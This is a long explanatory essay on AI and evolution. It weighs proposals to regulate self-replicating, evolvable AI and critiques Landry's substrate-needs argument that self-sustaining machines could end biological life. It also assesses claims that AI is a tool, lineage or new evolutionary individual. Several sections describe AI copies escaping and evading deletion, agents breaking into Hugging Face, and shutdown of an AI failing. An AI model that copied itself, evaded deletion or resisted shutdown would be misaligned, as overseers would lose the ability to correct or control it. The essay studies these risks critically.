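Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, propose that regulators check an AI system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one version to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as the system rewriting its own tools.
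- Some versions do better than others, whether at earning money, pleasing users or escaping deletion.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Several of these are already common in AI agents. Rana and Singh mention an agent that improved its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. The danger comes when all five work together in a loop that people cannot interrupt. For a population of escaped systems to grow, each copy would have to make more than one new copy on average before somebody deleted it. If the average fell below one, the population would die out, as smallpox did. In a growing population, every attempt at deletion would favour the copies hardest to delete.

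Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will go feral, by accident or through deliberate release, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails. An escaped chatbot would start with the manners its developers had trained into it, and selection would take time to remove them.

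Domestication could also end even if the models never leave the company's computers. Hendrycks warns that if AI systems take over the work of developing new AI systems, people will have less influence over what the next generation is like.

All these researchers write about harm to people. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans", while Boudry and Friederich describe a danger to human societies. The PNAS researchers give one example of wider destruction. Billions of years ago, cyanobacteria began to release oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. But many of those organisms survived in places without oxygen, and their descendants live in mud and animals' guts today.

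Natural selection would also be unlikely to favour AI systems that killed everything while they still depended on people for electricity and repairs, because the systems would stop working without them. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 essay, argues that computers cannot succeed humans by evolution until they can replicate completely without human help. For physical machines, that means mining the metal, making the chips and running the power stations as well as copying the software.

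## Would machines that sustain themselves make the Earth uninhabitable?

If machines could mine their own metal, make their own chips and run their own power stations, they would keep working after all life had died. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, argues that such machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if the first superintelligence wanted to protect life. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary for general readers of one of Landry's works, states the conclusion that all carbon-based life on the planet would end.

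This argument is called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon and metal for machines or carbon compounds for organisms. According to the theory, machines would gradually come to serve the needs of their own material, whatever goals they started with. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, argues that nobody could build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life, and that the only safe course is therefore not to build one.

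Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have done the most to explain Landry's argument. Ellen, who calls Landry a mentor, presented it in *The Control Problem* (2023), and Petillo condensed it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024). Petillo tries only to show that the argument is plausible and doesn't say whether it is true, though he became less sceptical as he came to understand it.

### The nine steps

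Petillo breaks the argument down like this:

1. No system, however intelligent, can sense, predict and control everything around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Some of these effects make parts of the machinery grow or spread more than the AI intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
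5. Keeping the original goals in place against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that best meet their own needs replace the others.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based organisms need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over organisms.
9. The machines therefore expand until they have destroyed all biological life as a side effect.

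Ellen is referring to any machinery that learns and can maintain and replace all its own parts without people. Those parts can be chips, robots, factories or pieces of code. A fully automated economy would count, even if no single mind ran it.

The parts vary because of random errors, but also because the machinery learns new code and connects old components in new ways. Some of these changes will happen to help a part last longer or spread. Petillo compares this with cancer, where the immune system destroys most cancerous cells but a few escape and can kill the body.

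Ellen draws a comparison with *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host. The rat is far more intelligent than the parasite, but this doesn't protect it. Ellen thinks self-sustaining machines would be in a worse position than the rat, because many of the changes that spread would help the machinery as a whole. Any safeguard that protected humans would hold the machinery back, so selection would tend to remove it.

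### Harm that nobody plans

In the argument from resources, an AI clears a forest because it has worked out that a data centre there would serve its goals. Landry's argument does not depend on such a plan. To illustrate how change can happen without one, Ellen gives the example of dinosaurs whose hair-like filaments became feathers, although no dinosaur was trying to fly.

Suppose an AI runs a thousand automated factories and has the goal of protecting the wildlife around them. In a few factories, the cooling system slightly dries the surrounding air, so the machines corrode less and last longer. The maintenance software copies settings from whichever factories have the fewest breakdowns, so the drying spreads although nobody chose it. Other changes spread in the same way, and after thousands of rounds of copying, the land around the factories suits machines but few living things.

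Like Landry, Hendrycks and the researchers who warn of evolvable AI expect natural selection to act on AI systems, but they worry mainly about traits such as deception. Landry argues that the dangerous trait can be an effect on the air, water or soil that no part of the system has tracked.

### What chips need and what cells need

Ellen uses temperature to illustrate the conflict between machines and organisms. Making chips involves heating material above 1,400 °C, roughly the melting point of silicon, and finished chips compute best when they are very cold. Humans need to stay close to room temperature throughout their lives. Above 1,400 °C the carbon compounds in their bodies would burn, and below 0 °C ice crystals would destroy their cells.

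This is a weak illustration, because people already work in chip factories, where the furnace is hot but the room around it isn't. Computers also run well at temperatures that suit people. Ellen says hardware can withstand a much wider range of conditions than a human body, but this means machines could tolerate the Earth as it is, and doesn't show that they need to change it.

Ellen accepts that an AI could measure and control temperature and pressure locally, but calls this misleading because machines would also need countless subtler conditions that no AI could track. Elsewhere he mentions low oxygen, little water and toxic chemicals, which are plausible examples because oxygen and water corrode metal. But factories already seal sensitive parts off from air and moisture, which is much cheaper than changing the atmosphere.

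The conflict worsens as the machinery grows. A forest can coexist with a few foundries but not with foundries covering a continent, and enough industry anywhere on Earth would overheat the planet. The step about incompatible needs therefore depends on the machines expanding without limit, which the steps about selection and control are supposed to establish.

### How much control is enough?

Several readers of Petillo's summary, and Ellen too, identified the step about control as the crux. Ellen describes control as a loop. An AI has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with what it wants, and act to correct any difference. Something can go wrong at every stage, and the gaps add up. If an AI dealt successfully with 99 per cent of relevant effects at each of the five stages, and the failures were independent, it would control about 95 per cent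 of them overall:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

Petillo uses two examples from physics to explain why prediction can be difficult. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the chaotic movements of its molecules average out. The paths of three bodies orbiting one another are much harder to predict because a tiny error in measuring their positions grows exponentially. If the world behaves more like the three bodies, an AI could not calculate the long-term effects of its actions.

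But an engineer can control something without being able to predict it far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point where the pulls of the Sun and the Earth make its orbit unstable, so it would drift away if left alone. Its operators keep it there with small thruster burns every few weeks, and they do not need to know where it would be in 50 years without them.

Likewise, an AI that wanted to keep forests alive would not have to trace every side effect of every factory. It could watch the forests and investigate if the trees began to die. Landry's supporters could reply that some damage is irreversible by the time anyone can see it, or that an AI might notice the damage and still fail to stop its own parts from causing it. Ellen compares this second failure to humanity's failure to stop climate change, which people have measured in detail for decades. Both dangers are real, but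 neither is certain to occur.

There are two claims here that are easy to run together:

- control possible < complete control
- control possible < control needed

Hardly anyone would dispute that complete control of such machines is impossible. It would follow that we can't control them enough to protect life only if protecting life required complete control, and Landry's supporters have not shown that it does. Ellen himself says that all control is incomplete and that the question is whether more control is possible than is needed. Petillo says proving this step is beyond the scope of his summary.

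### Error correction and redundancy

A reader of Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023) suggested that an AI could run a large population of identical copies that constantly checked one another's software and switched off any copy that had changed. Natural selection needs variation, so it would have almost nothing to act on if the checks removed almost all the differences between copies.

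Redundancy can be remarkably effective. Suppose three copies of a program vote on every decision, and each copy is independently wrong 1 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If three copies make errors independently, a majority vote reduces an error rate of one in 100 to about one in 3,400, and more copies would reduce it further. If each copy were wrong 60 per cent of the time, however, voting would raise the error rate to about 65 per cent.

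Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on the far future, says in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025) that people can combine error-prone processes into a far more reliable one if the errors are rare enough to begin with. He says something like this might happen with AI.

Ellen agrees that error correction works for single bits of data and, in the discussion of Petillo's summary, that backups work well in aircraft, whose software isn't constantly changing. But he doubts the same methods would work for a neural network that makes things up, or for a whole automated economy, where it is unclear what counts as an error. He adds that when a system removes the harmful variants it can detect, the ones it can't detect are left to spread, much as insects resistant to a pesticide survive and multiply.

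Ellen is right that the voting calculation has limits. It assumes that the copies fail independently, but identical copies that have learned the same wrong lesson will all vote for it. An AI could, however, keep its goals and safeguards fixed, check them strictly, and let the rest of its software learn. Ellen's own description of hardware supports the objection. He says chips are so stable and standardised that the same code runs the same way on all of them. That uniformity makes exact copying and checking easier for machines than for cells.

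### Would a more intelligent system have more control?

People run some very complicated systems with very low failure rates, and one of Petillo's readers expected a superintelligence to do better. It could also work below the limit of its abilities and use the spare capacity for safety. The critic of Ellen who discussed identical copies added that deliberate engineering already works much faster than natural selection.

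Ellen replies that intelligence has a drawback, because a more intelligent system needs more parts, and the number of ways they can interact grows faster than the number of parts. Doubling the parts from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the possible pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000, and the number of larger combinations grows faster still. He also thinks that selection is more thorough than design, because it acts on every physical effect a thing has. People designed the camera quickly, but it cannot clean or heal itself as an eye can.

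Another reply to Petillo's reader cites the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in 2024. Boeing and its regulator had many layers of checks, and had become more careful after two fatal crashes, but the panel still came off. The incident shows that careful organisations can miss things, but not that small failures must build up until everyone dies. Nobody on the aircraft was killed, and airlines inspected the other planes of the same type.

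Cancer, Petillo's own comparison, is evidence against the idea that larger systems must be harder to control. A whale has far more cells than a human, and any of them could turn cancerous, but whales get cancer far less often than their cell count would suggest. Large animals seem to have evolved better ways of suppressing it. Ellen could answer that natural selection favoured those defences because they helped whales survive, whereas a safeguard for humans would not help machines survive. That distinction is fair, and it means that an AI would have to maintain the safeguard deliberately, against selection. Whether it could do so is the question in dispute.

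In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, a reader named Mitchell suggested that a civilisation of AI systems might have a lasting custom of leaving the biosphere alone. Mitchell's example was the long-standing custom among most Hindus in India of not eating cows, although cows are edible and common. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is brief in evolutionary terms, and that cows and humans need nearly the same environment. He also thought that almost every machine would have to show restraint, since one group that kept expanding would be enough to kill everyone.

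The reply about time makes more sense in generations than in years. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, and machines that replaced themselves every month would go through that many in 13 years. Measured in years, the reply seems to conflict with Landry's estimate, which Ellen also reports, that machines would cause extinction throughout the ecosystem in less than 500 years. The reply about unanimity is less convincing, because machines with the goal of protecting life could police the others.

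### How long would it take?

One reader of Petillo's summary suspected that any proof would rely on infinite time, over which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo answered that the original arguments don't assume infinite time or periods too long to matter. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen says the "long term" would be infinite in theory but means decades to centuries in practice.

The gap between theory and practice matters a great deal. Suppose the machinery has a constant chance p of causing extinction each year. The chance that it has done so after t years is:

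1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

If the chance of machines making the Earth uninhabitable is the same every year and above zero, the total chance approaches certainty over time. At 1 per cent a year, it is over 99 per cent after 500 years, but at one in a million a year, it is about 0.05 per cent. If the machinery becomes safer with time, the total may never approach certainty. For example, if the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would stay below 2 per cent forever. Landry's conclusion therefore requires the yearly chance not to fall too quickly.

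Ellen gives four reasons for the 500-year estimate. Machines would start with ready-made software, copy it almost instantly, and replace their hardware within days or months. The planet would also need to change much more before it suited them, which Ellen takes to mean stronger pressure to change it. These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but they do not give a number of years, and Ellen does not show how Landry arrived at 500. That also seems too short for every organism to die, because heat from the surface would take thousands of years to reach microbes a kilometre down in the rock.

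Petillo considers whether machines might stop before consuming the last pockets of life, because the gains would shrink. He calls this objection "grasping at straws" and says that sceptics must explain why any part of the biosphere would remain off limits. But selection does not favour expansion that takes more resources than it yields, and machines could get very little energy from deep rock. Even if every other step is sound, the argument gives more reason to expect the end of forests and animals than the end of all life.

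### Leaving the Earth, or shutting down

Mitchell pointed out that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen compared expecting them to leave Earth with expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. A population cannot decide anything unless something coordinates it, and machines that stayed on Earth, close to existing mines and factories, would multiply more easily than those that left. This is a good argument against the idea that machines would leave on their own, but a weaker one against the possibility that a superintelligence would deliberately build its industry on other planets and stop rival machines from growing on Earth, unless one already accepts that such control is impossible.

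Another objection is that an aligned AI could work out Landry's argument. If it cared about people and concluded that its continued existence would kill them, it could switch itself off, perhaps after warning them not to build another. One of Petillo's readers compared such an AI to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon.

Petillo thinks the answer depends on timing. An AI still inside a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators that building it was a bad idea. One that already ran much of the world might be too late, because the parts hardest to shut down would survive the attempt. Landry questions whether the AI would still care about people by then, and Ellen adds that it might no longer control its own parts.

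These replies show only that shutdown could fail. If an aligned AI shut itself down in time, life would survive and the theory's conclusion would be false, although its advice against building such a system would look sensible.

Ellen's critic also suggested that the AI could copy itself onto biological computers. Ellen answered that a system with living parts like ours would no longer be artificial in his sense, and would probably lack the abilities people expect of it. He accepts that his theory would apply little, if at all, to engineered organisms. The theory therefore covers standardised, self-sustaining machinery, but not every possible superintelligence.

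### Has anyone proved it?

Nobody appears to have published a formal proof of substrate-needs convergence that independent researchers have checked. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, which announced a project to write part of such a proof, says that Landry had formalised his reasoning in computer programs and precise analytical language, but that no theorem existed in mathematical notation. This made his reasoning hard for other researchers to verify. The project was due to run in early 2025, with Sandberg as research lead.

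Ellen separates two claims such a proof might establish. The first is that nobody can guarantee the risk of human extinction from self-sustaining AI will stay below an acceptable level. The second is that this risk rises towards certainty. The project dealt only with the first claim and left the extinction of organic life as "next work".

Sandberg and Landry arrived at the project's model over five conversations. It represents the AI and its alignment system as functions on strings of ones and zeros. These functions vary in how complex they are and in how "hashy" they are, meaning how much they behave like a hash function, which scrambles data so thoroughly that a tiny change in the input gives a completely different output. The aim is to find out when the alignment system can keep the AI's output within the desired range.

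If the AI behaved like a perfect hash function, controlling it would soon become practically impossible. Finding an input that produces a particular 20-bit output would take around a million attempts, and each extra bit would double the work. A thermostat, by contrast, hardly scrambles its input and is easy to control. A proof about the model would therefore not establish how closely a real machine economy would resemble a hash function, and engineers usually try to build systems in which small changes have small effects.

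Sandberg describes the impossibility of guaranteed control as a "thesis" and proposes the model as a way to analyse it. His involvement is a reason to take the question seriously, but it doesn't mean he endorses the answer. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, a report from the programme that hosted the project, calls the work "a first, exploratory step". The team was still asking whether the resources needed for control grow steadily, exponentially or in sudden jumps as systems become more complex. Landry's argument depends on those resources growing beyond what any system could supply.

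Researchers have proved related claims. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a "universal alignment verifier", an algorithm that could tell whether any given program's behaviour is safe. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science from the 1950s, rules out such an algorithm. But developers don't need to check every possible program, and they could design one that is easy to check. A program may also be safe even if nobody can prove it, so this result does not show that AI would destroy anything.

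Ellen has asked critics for patience, noting that other impossibility proofs, such as the logician Kurt Gödel's, needed unfamiliar methods and took time to be accepted. The request is reasonable, but many supposed proofs have also turned out to be wrong. One reader of his exchange with Mitchell thought the central claim, that evolution would overwhelm control, seemed "more asserted than proven", which is a fair description so far.

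### A risk instead of a certainty

Mitchell thought the claim of logical inevitability weakened an otherwise valuable argument. A more modest version would be that self-sustaining machines might drift from their original goals and damage the biosphere, even if they started out aligned. This is plausible, and a test before release could not rule it out, because the drift might begin decades later.

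To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how often harmful variants arise, how much faster they spread than harmless ones, and what share of them the AI catches. As with the corner-cutting agents, the AI could keep harmful variants rare without catching them all. But the risk is serious if the AI catches a smaller share of them as the machinery grows.

Researchers could begin to test this by letting programs evolve in a sealed software environment, as in Tierra and Avida, and giving another program the job of protecting something that the evolving programs would gain from destroying. They could then enlarge the environment and measure how quickly the resources the protector needed increased. If those resources stayed manageable, the premise about control would look doubtful, while a sharp and repeated rise would support the weaker argument. Showing that real machines need conditions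 that kill organisms would still take evidence from chemistry and engineering.

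## In what sense is AI a tool or extension of biological evolution?

Landry treats machines and organisms as rivals for the same planet. Other writers start from the fact that organisms made the machines. They describe AI as a tool, product or extension of evolution, and they may mean any of four claims:

- AI is a tool that evolved organisms make, as beavers make dams.
- AI belongs to one unbroken lineage of information that began with the first cells.
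- AI and humans are merging into a new kind of individual.
- Living things and technologies both change through one general process of variation and selection.

A person can accept one of these and reject the rest, and each needs its own evidence.

### Is AI like a beaver's dam?

An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as a beaver's teeth and fur. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that it can include things outside the body, such as a beaver's dam. Genes influence how beavers build, so the dam is an effect of those genes just as the teeth are. Laland and Sterelny (2006) explain that standard evolutionary theory treats dam-building like any other trait, as the result of gene variants outcompeting alternatives that have since disappeared.

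Dawkins's test is strict. It isn't enough for an animal to make something useful. Differences in the thing it makes must affect how well the genes behind those differences spread. For dams, this means:

1. Beavers carry different variants of some gene.
2. The variants lead to different dams.
3. Beavers with better dams raise more young.
4. The variant behind the better dams becomes more common.

In simplified form, the two middle steps multiply:

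gene's gain through the dam = effect of the gene on the dam × effect of the dam on the number of young

If a gene variant makes beavers build dams 10 centimetres higher, and each extra centimetre leads to 0.1 per cent more surviving young, the variant leaves 1 per cent more copies each generation. If the variant had no effect on the dam's height, or the height had no effect on survival, natural selection could not favour the variant through the dam, however useful the dam was.

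Dawkins concluded that an architect's buildings fail this test because a building's design doesn't affect how likely the architect's particular gene variants are to spread.

AI seems to fail for the same reason. Genes may slightly influence who enjoys mathematics, but nobody has found a genetic variant that changes the design of a language model. Large teams build these models, which differ mostly because of data, chips, money and engineering decisions. There is also no evidence that building a better model leads an engineer to have more children. ChatGPT appeared less than four years ago, which is a small part of one human generation.

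It is more plausible that the general human capacity for toolmaking is an adaptation, since genes that helped our ancestors make tools probably spread because tools kept people alive. That doesn't make every tool an adaptation, just as doughnuts aren't adaptations even though our taste for sugar probably evolved because sugar was scarce and nourishing.

Rodrigues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Extended Phenotypes, and the Bio-Evolutionary Anthropocene Hypothesis*, a preprint without formal peer review, calls AI an extended human phenotype because it depends on people to design the algorithms, build the computers and supply the energy, while humans can live without AI. This accurately describes today's AI, but dependence isn't Dawkins's test for an extended phenotype. Head lice, for example, cannot live without people either, and they are not part of the human phenotype.

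AI could still affect human evolution. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) points out that phone apps already influence whom people choose as partners and how they look after their health, which can change how many children they have. Biologists call this niche construction, in which organisms alter their surroundings and so change which traits natural selection favours. Niche construction describes AI better than the extended phenotype does, because it doesn't require a gene for the app's design.

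People can also call AI a tool without referring to genes. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models let people use information that other people have accumulated, as writing does, and that it is a mistake to see them mainly as intelligent agents. That description fits a chatbot answering questions about history, but it fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face less well. Those agents were still technology, since they ran on computers that people owned and could switch off, but "cultural technology" leaves out much of what they did.

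### One lineage since the first cells

Sara Walker's essay *AI is life* places technology in the same lineage as living things, because technology comes from humans and humans come from the first cells. Life began about 3.8 billion years ago, and every organism alive today carries genetic information with a history going back to that time. Walker argues that evolution also produced information outside genes, such as language and science. ChatGPT could not exist without human language, just as ravens could not exist without the dinosaurs and the evolution of feathers. Satellites depended on Newton's law of gravitation, which depended on geometry, clocks and animals capable of abstract thought.

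Walker then says that technology "is life". She defines "life" as anything that only evolution and selection can produce, which includes pencils and satellites. Something is "alive" if it is actively taking part in those processes, so a dead cat is life but is not alive. She compares the idea to Newton's discovery that the Moon falls by the same rule as objects on Earth, and hopes that a similar law will unite biology and technology.

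The historical part of this is almost certainly true. Refuting it would require finding a computer that no organism helped produce. Walker's claim that complex objects don't arise without evolution is easier to test, because finding many copies of a complex object on a planet that never had life would count against it. She helped develop assembly theory, which measures an object's complexity by the smallest number of steps needed to build it. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, notes that scientists have not widely accepted the theory as a way to tell living things from non-living ones.

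"Lineage" is the wrong word for AI's relationship to biological life. A daughter cell gets a copy of its parent's DNA, while ChatGPT has no DNA and exists because humans wrote text and built computers. A dinosaur's footprint would not exist without the dinosaur either, but it is not the dinosaur's descendant. The case for calling language models descendants is stronger, since they preserve much of the information in human writing, but a library does this too and is not a descendant.

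We also learn very little about AI in particular from the claim, because plastic bags and nuclear warheads belong to the lineage for the same reason. The claim is about where AI came from, so it doesn't settle whether AI will always need organisms.

Walker suggests that AI may be the next major transition in the evolution of life on Earth. Training a large language model brings together writing from all over the world, and she sees this as an early form of thinking on a planetary scale.

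### What counts as a major transition?

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of major transitions in 1995, arguing that a small number of events account for much of the increase in life's complexity. In these transitions, separate genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies that reproduce as units. They also included humans, because language gave people a new way to store and pass on information.

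Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, distinguishes between a new way of passing on information and a new kind of individual. A honeybee colony produces daughter colonies that resemble it, so natural selection can act on whole colonies. Human societies compete and sometimes replace one another, but they don't have offspring in this way. Language may therefore have been a major transition without turning a society into an individual.

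Biologists also distinguish transitions among relatives, such as the cells of one animal, from transitions among unrelated partners, such as the two microbes. Relatives already share much of their heredity and mainly need a way to reproduce as a group, while unrelated partners need a way to pass on their partnership. A merger of humans and AI would usually be of the second kind.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive and AI researcher, thinks such partnerships play the leading part in evolution. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* reports a talk in which he said that random mutation and natural selection are only half the story, and that the other half is symbiogenesis, a theory associated with the biologist Lynn Margulis, in which different organisms merge into a more complex one. He believes organisms are literally computers, so a merger creates a parallel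 computer that can do more than either partner could.

He also described an experiment he ran at Google, which started with random strings of bytes in a programming language with only eight instructions. After a few million interactions, self-copying programs appeared and grew more complex. This is good evidence that copying can start in software without anyone writing a program to do it. But the experiment contained no people, so it doesn't show that humans and AI are merging. Symbiosis also doesn't replace natural selection, because selection still affects which mergers last.

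### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, asked whether humans and AI might merge as they grow more dependent on each other. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in the feedback loop in which people train AI systems that then influence them. In the future they imagine, humans would provide energy and reproduction, while AI would handle information. The institute calls the idea speculative.

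The history of life suggests three things to check before calling two partners one individual:

- Joint reproduction. The partnership has offspring that are also partnerships and resemble their parents. Humans and AI don't do this. People have children without AI, and companies train new models whether or not anyone has children.
- Division of labour. Each partner does work that the other relies on. Humans and AI do this to some extent, but so do farmers and their oxen.
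- Loss of independent reproduction. Neither partner can reproduce alone any longer. People plainly can, and AI systems have not yet sustained themselves without people, so they have no such independence to lose.

Rainey thinks joint reproduction would be surprisingly easy to arrange. A law could require every child to receive an AI device with information copied from the parents' devices, which would not involve changing human DNA. Pairs of person and device would then differ, pass on their differences and have more or fewer children partly because of them, so the pairs would meet Lewontin's three conditions. Families already do this on a small scale when children inherit old phones with the apps still installed.

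A laboratory experiment supports part of the argument. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with two strains of bacteria, one red and one green. A well with equal numbers of each looked yellow. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells and used two samples from each to start 60 new ones. When they picked wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the yellowest wells, the mixture survived. Selection on whole communities had outweighed the green cells' advantage within each one.

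But the two strains didn't become dependent on each other, and the experimenters did all the choosing. Rainey expects that further selection would produce real dependence, after which the outside rules would no longer be needed. In humans, the time this might take is a problem. Thirty-five rounds took the bacteria 70 days, but 35 human generations would take about 875 years, at 25 years each. A rule about AI devices would have to last that long unless dependence evolved much faster.

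Heredity is a further problem. Breeders use a simple equation to predict how far selection will shift a trait:

change in the next generation = share of the difference that offspring inherit × difference between the chosen parents and the average

Suppose the families with the most children have AI systems that score 10 points above average on some trait. If the children inherit 80 per cent of this difference, the next generation's average rises by 8 points. But if a company replaces nearly everything on the device with its newest standard model, so the children inherit only 5 per cent of the difference, the average rises by half a point. Today's language models are much closer to the second case, because millions of unrelated people use the same few models and companies replace them within months.

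Rainey also considers the objection that hammers affect human survival too, and that people and hammers depend on each other much as people and AI do. He answers that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two could adapt to each other far more quickly. This difference makes dependence more likely, but it doesn't make people and AI reproduce together.

### Parts that begin as products

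The two microbes that formed the complex cell had separate ancestors that reproduced on their own. AI has no such ancestors, because people made it. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that a new individual could also form when a lineage produces a new part from within itself and begins to inherit it. He calls this an autogenic transition. He thinks biologists could easily overlook one, because the new part would at first look like a mere product or tool.

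Most things that a lineage produces never become partners in a new individual. Cells often make spare copies of genes, which may take on new functions but remain part of the same organism. Languages and tools change how people live without becoming part of their biological inheritance. A few cancers, however, have become separate evolving lineages. One, which spreads between dogs during mating, consists of cells descended from a single dog's tumour. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a group could later found new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new animals. The cancers are good evidence that something an organism produces can become an evolving lineage, and the microbes show that such a lineage can become part of a larger individual's life cycle. In both cases, though, the new lineage consisted of cells that could already divide.

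Rainey describes three ways AI might become involved:

- AI systems last for a long time and influence which people have children, but neither the systems nor their partnerships with people reproduce. He thinks current language models broadly fit this description.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own, then form lasting partnerships with people.
- Children inherit AI systems from their parents, so that the systems become part of how people develop.

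He regards inherited AI as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The AI would be part of the offspring that natural selection acted on, unlike a beaver's dam, which young beavers may inherit but which normally remains part of their surroundings.

Companies might provide another route. They vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff, and the new company would resemble the original. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* proposes replicating organisations of this kind because it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could otherwise undergo such a transition. However, copying a workplace doesn't join the reproduction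 of people and machines. Fast-food chains already copy restaurants from manuals, and their cooks still have children independently of the company.

A true merger between humans and AI would lead to a loss of autonomy. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they started the partnership.

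In 2023, Rainey called transitions between humans and AI "imminently realizable", but in the 2026 paper he describes the analysis as speculative, which seems closer to the evidence. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a 2023 collection of papers, mentions rival proposals. One is that whole societies are slowly becoming organisms. Another is that closed groups of people and their cultures became a kind of early organism at least half a million years ago. It is hard to judge between these ideas because they are guesses about an individual that may not exist yet.

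Even if a human and an AI merged into one evolving individual, they might not form one thinking individual. An oak tree, for example, reproduces as a single organism but does not think. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human–AI pair would need to count as one thinking individual.

### One process in living and non-living things

In a preprint, William Sherwin, a biologist at the University of New South Wales, proposes a theory of evolution in which all information, living or not, undergoes four operations: innovation, copying, adaptation and movement. He calls the whole process "Pan-Evolution".

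Sherwin's examples include chemicals that speed up their own production. In one case, radiation turns such a chemical into a slightly different one that copies itself faster and takes over. This resembles mutation followed by natural selection, although neither chemical is alive. Another example is software that programmers breed. He thinks information that used to exist mainly in brains is moving into machines, and that humans and machines could separate into different environments, which he compares to the origin of a new species.

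Walker connects AI to biological life through a shared history, while Sherwin connects them through a shared kind of process. Life that began independently on Mars would not belong to Earth's lineage, but it could still evolve by variation and selection.

Information is a slippery thing to build the comparison on. Scientists often measure it with Shannon entropy, which depends on the share p of each symbol in a message:

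H = −Σ p ln p

Sherwin applies this to strings of 14 letters. A string of only o's has an entropy of 0. The string "hellohowareyou" scores 2.11, but so do the same letters in a meaningless order. Entropy therefore measures how much information a string could carry, but the string is informative only to somebody or something that can interpret it. Sherwin accepts this limit. A cell can use a gene and a computer can use a program, but this doesn't show that genes and programs evolve in similar ways just because both contain information.

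The best evidence for a general process comes from cases where researchers can watch copying, variation and selection happen, as in Tierra. The evidence is much weaker for technology or AI as a whole, where engineers plan many of the changes. Sherwin's four operations are so broad that it is hard to think of a technology that would not fit them. The theory would be more convincing if it predicted something that engineers and economists could not, such as which AI designs would spread and how fast.

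This claim is in some tension with the comparison with beaver dams. In his London Review of Books review of Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype*, Maynard Smith explains Dawkins's view that anything that can be copied accurately can be expected to produce effects that help it survive. Dawkins was defending his idea that pieces of culture can spread much as genes do. A beaver's dam helps beaver genes to spread. But if pieces of AI code spread by natural selection, the features that became common would be those that helped the code, whether or not they helped anyone's genes. Anyone who calls AI both an extended human phenotype and an evolving population therefore has to explain what its features help to spread.

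| Claim | What it asserts | What it predicts about AI's dependence on organisms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | People make AI as beavers make dams | AI needs people to build, power and repair it | Strong for present dependence; none that AI passes Dawkins's test |
| Lineage | AI is part of a history that began with the first cells | AI needed organisms to come into existence; no prediction about the future | Very strong for the shared history; whether AI is "life" depends on the definition |
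| New individual | Humans and AI are becoming one unit that reproduces together | Each comes to need the other, and neither can reproduce alone | Growing reliance on AI and suggestive experiments with microbes; no joint reproduction so far |
| General process | Variation and selection shape both organisms and technologies | No permanent need for organisms if machines can copy and maintain themselves | Good for some chemicals and simple programs; weak for technology as a whole |

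## If AI comes from evolution, does that make life safe?

Evolved animals built AI, so in one sense it plainly comes from evolution. Some people take comfort from this. Their argument includes a premise that they usually leave unstated:

1. AI is a product of life.
2. Products of life serve or preserve life. (This is the unstated premise.)
3. So AI will not end life.

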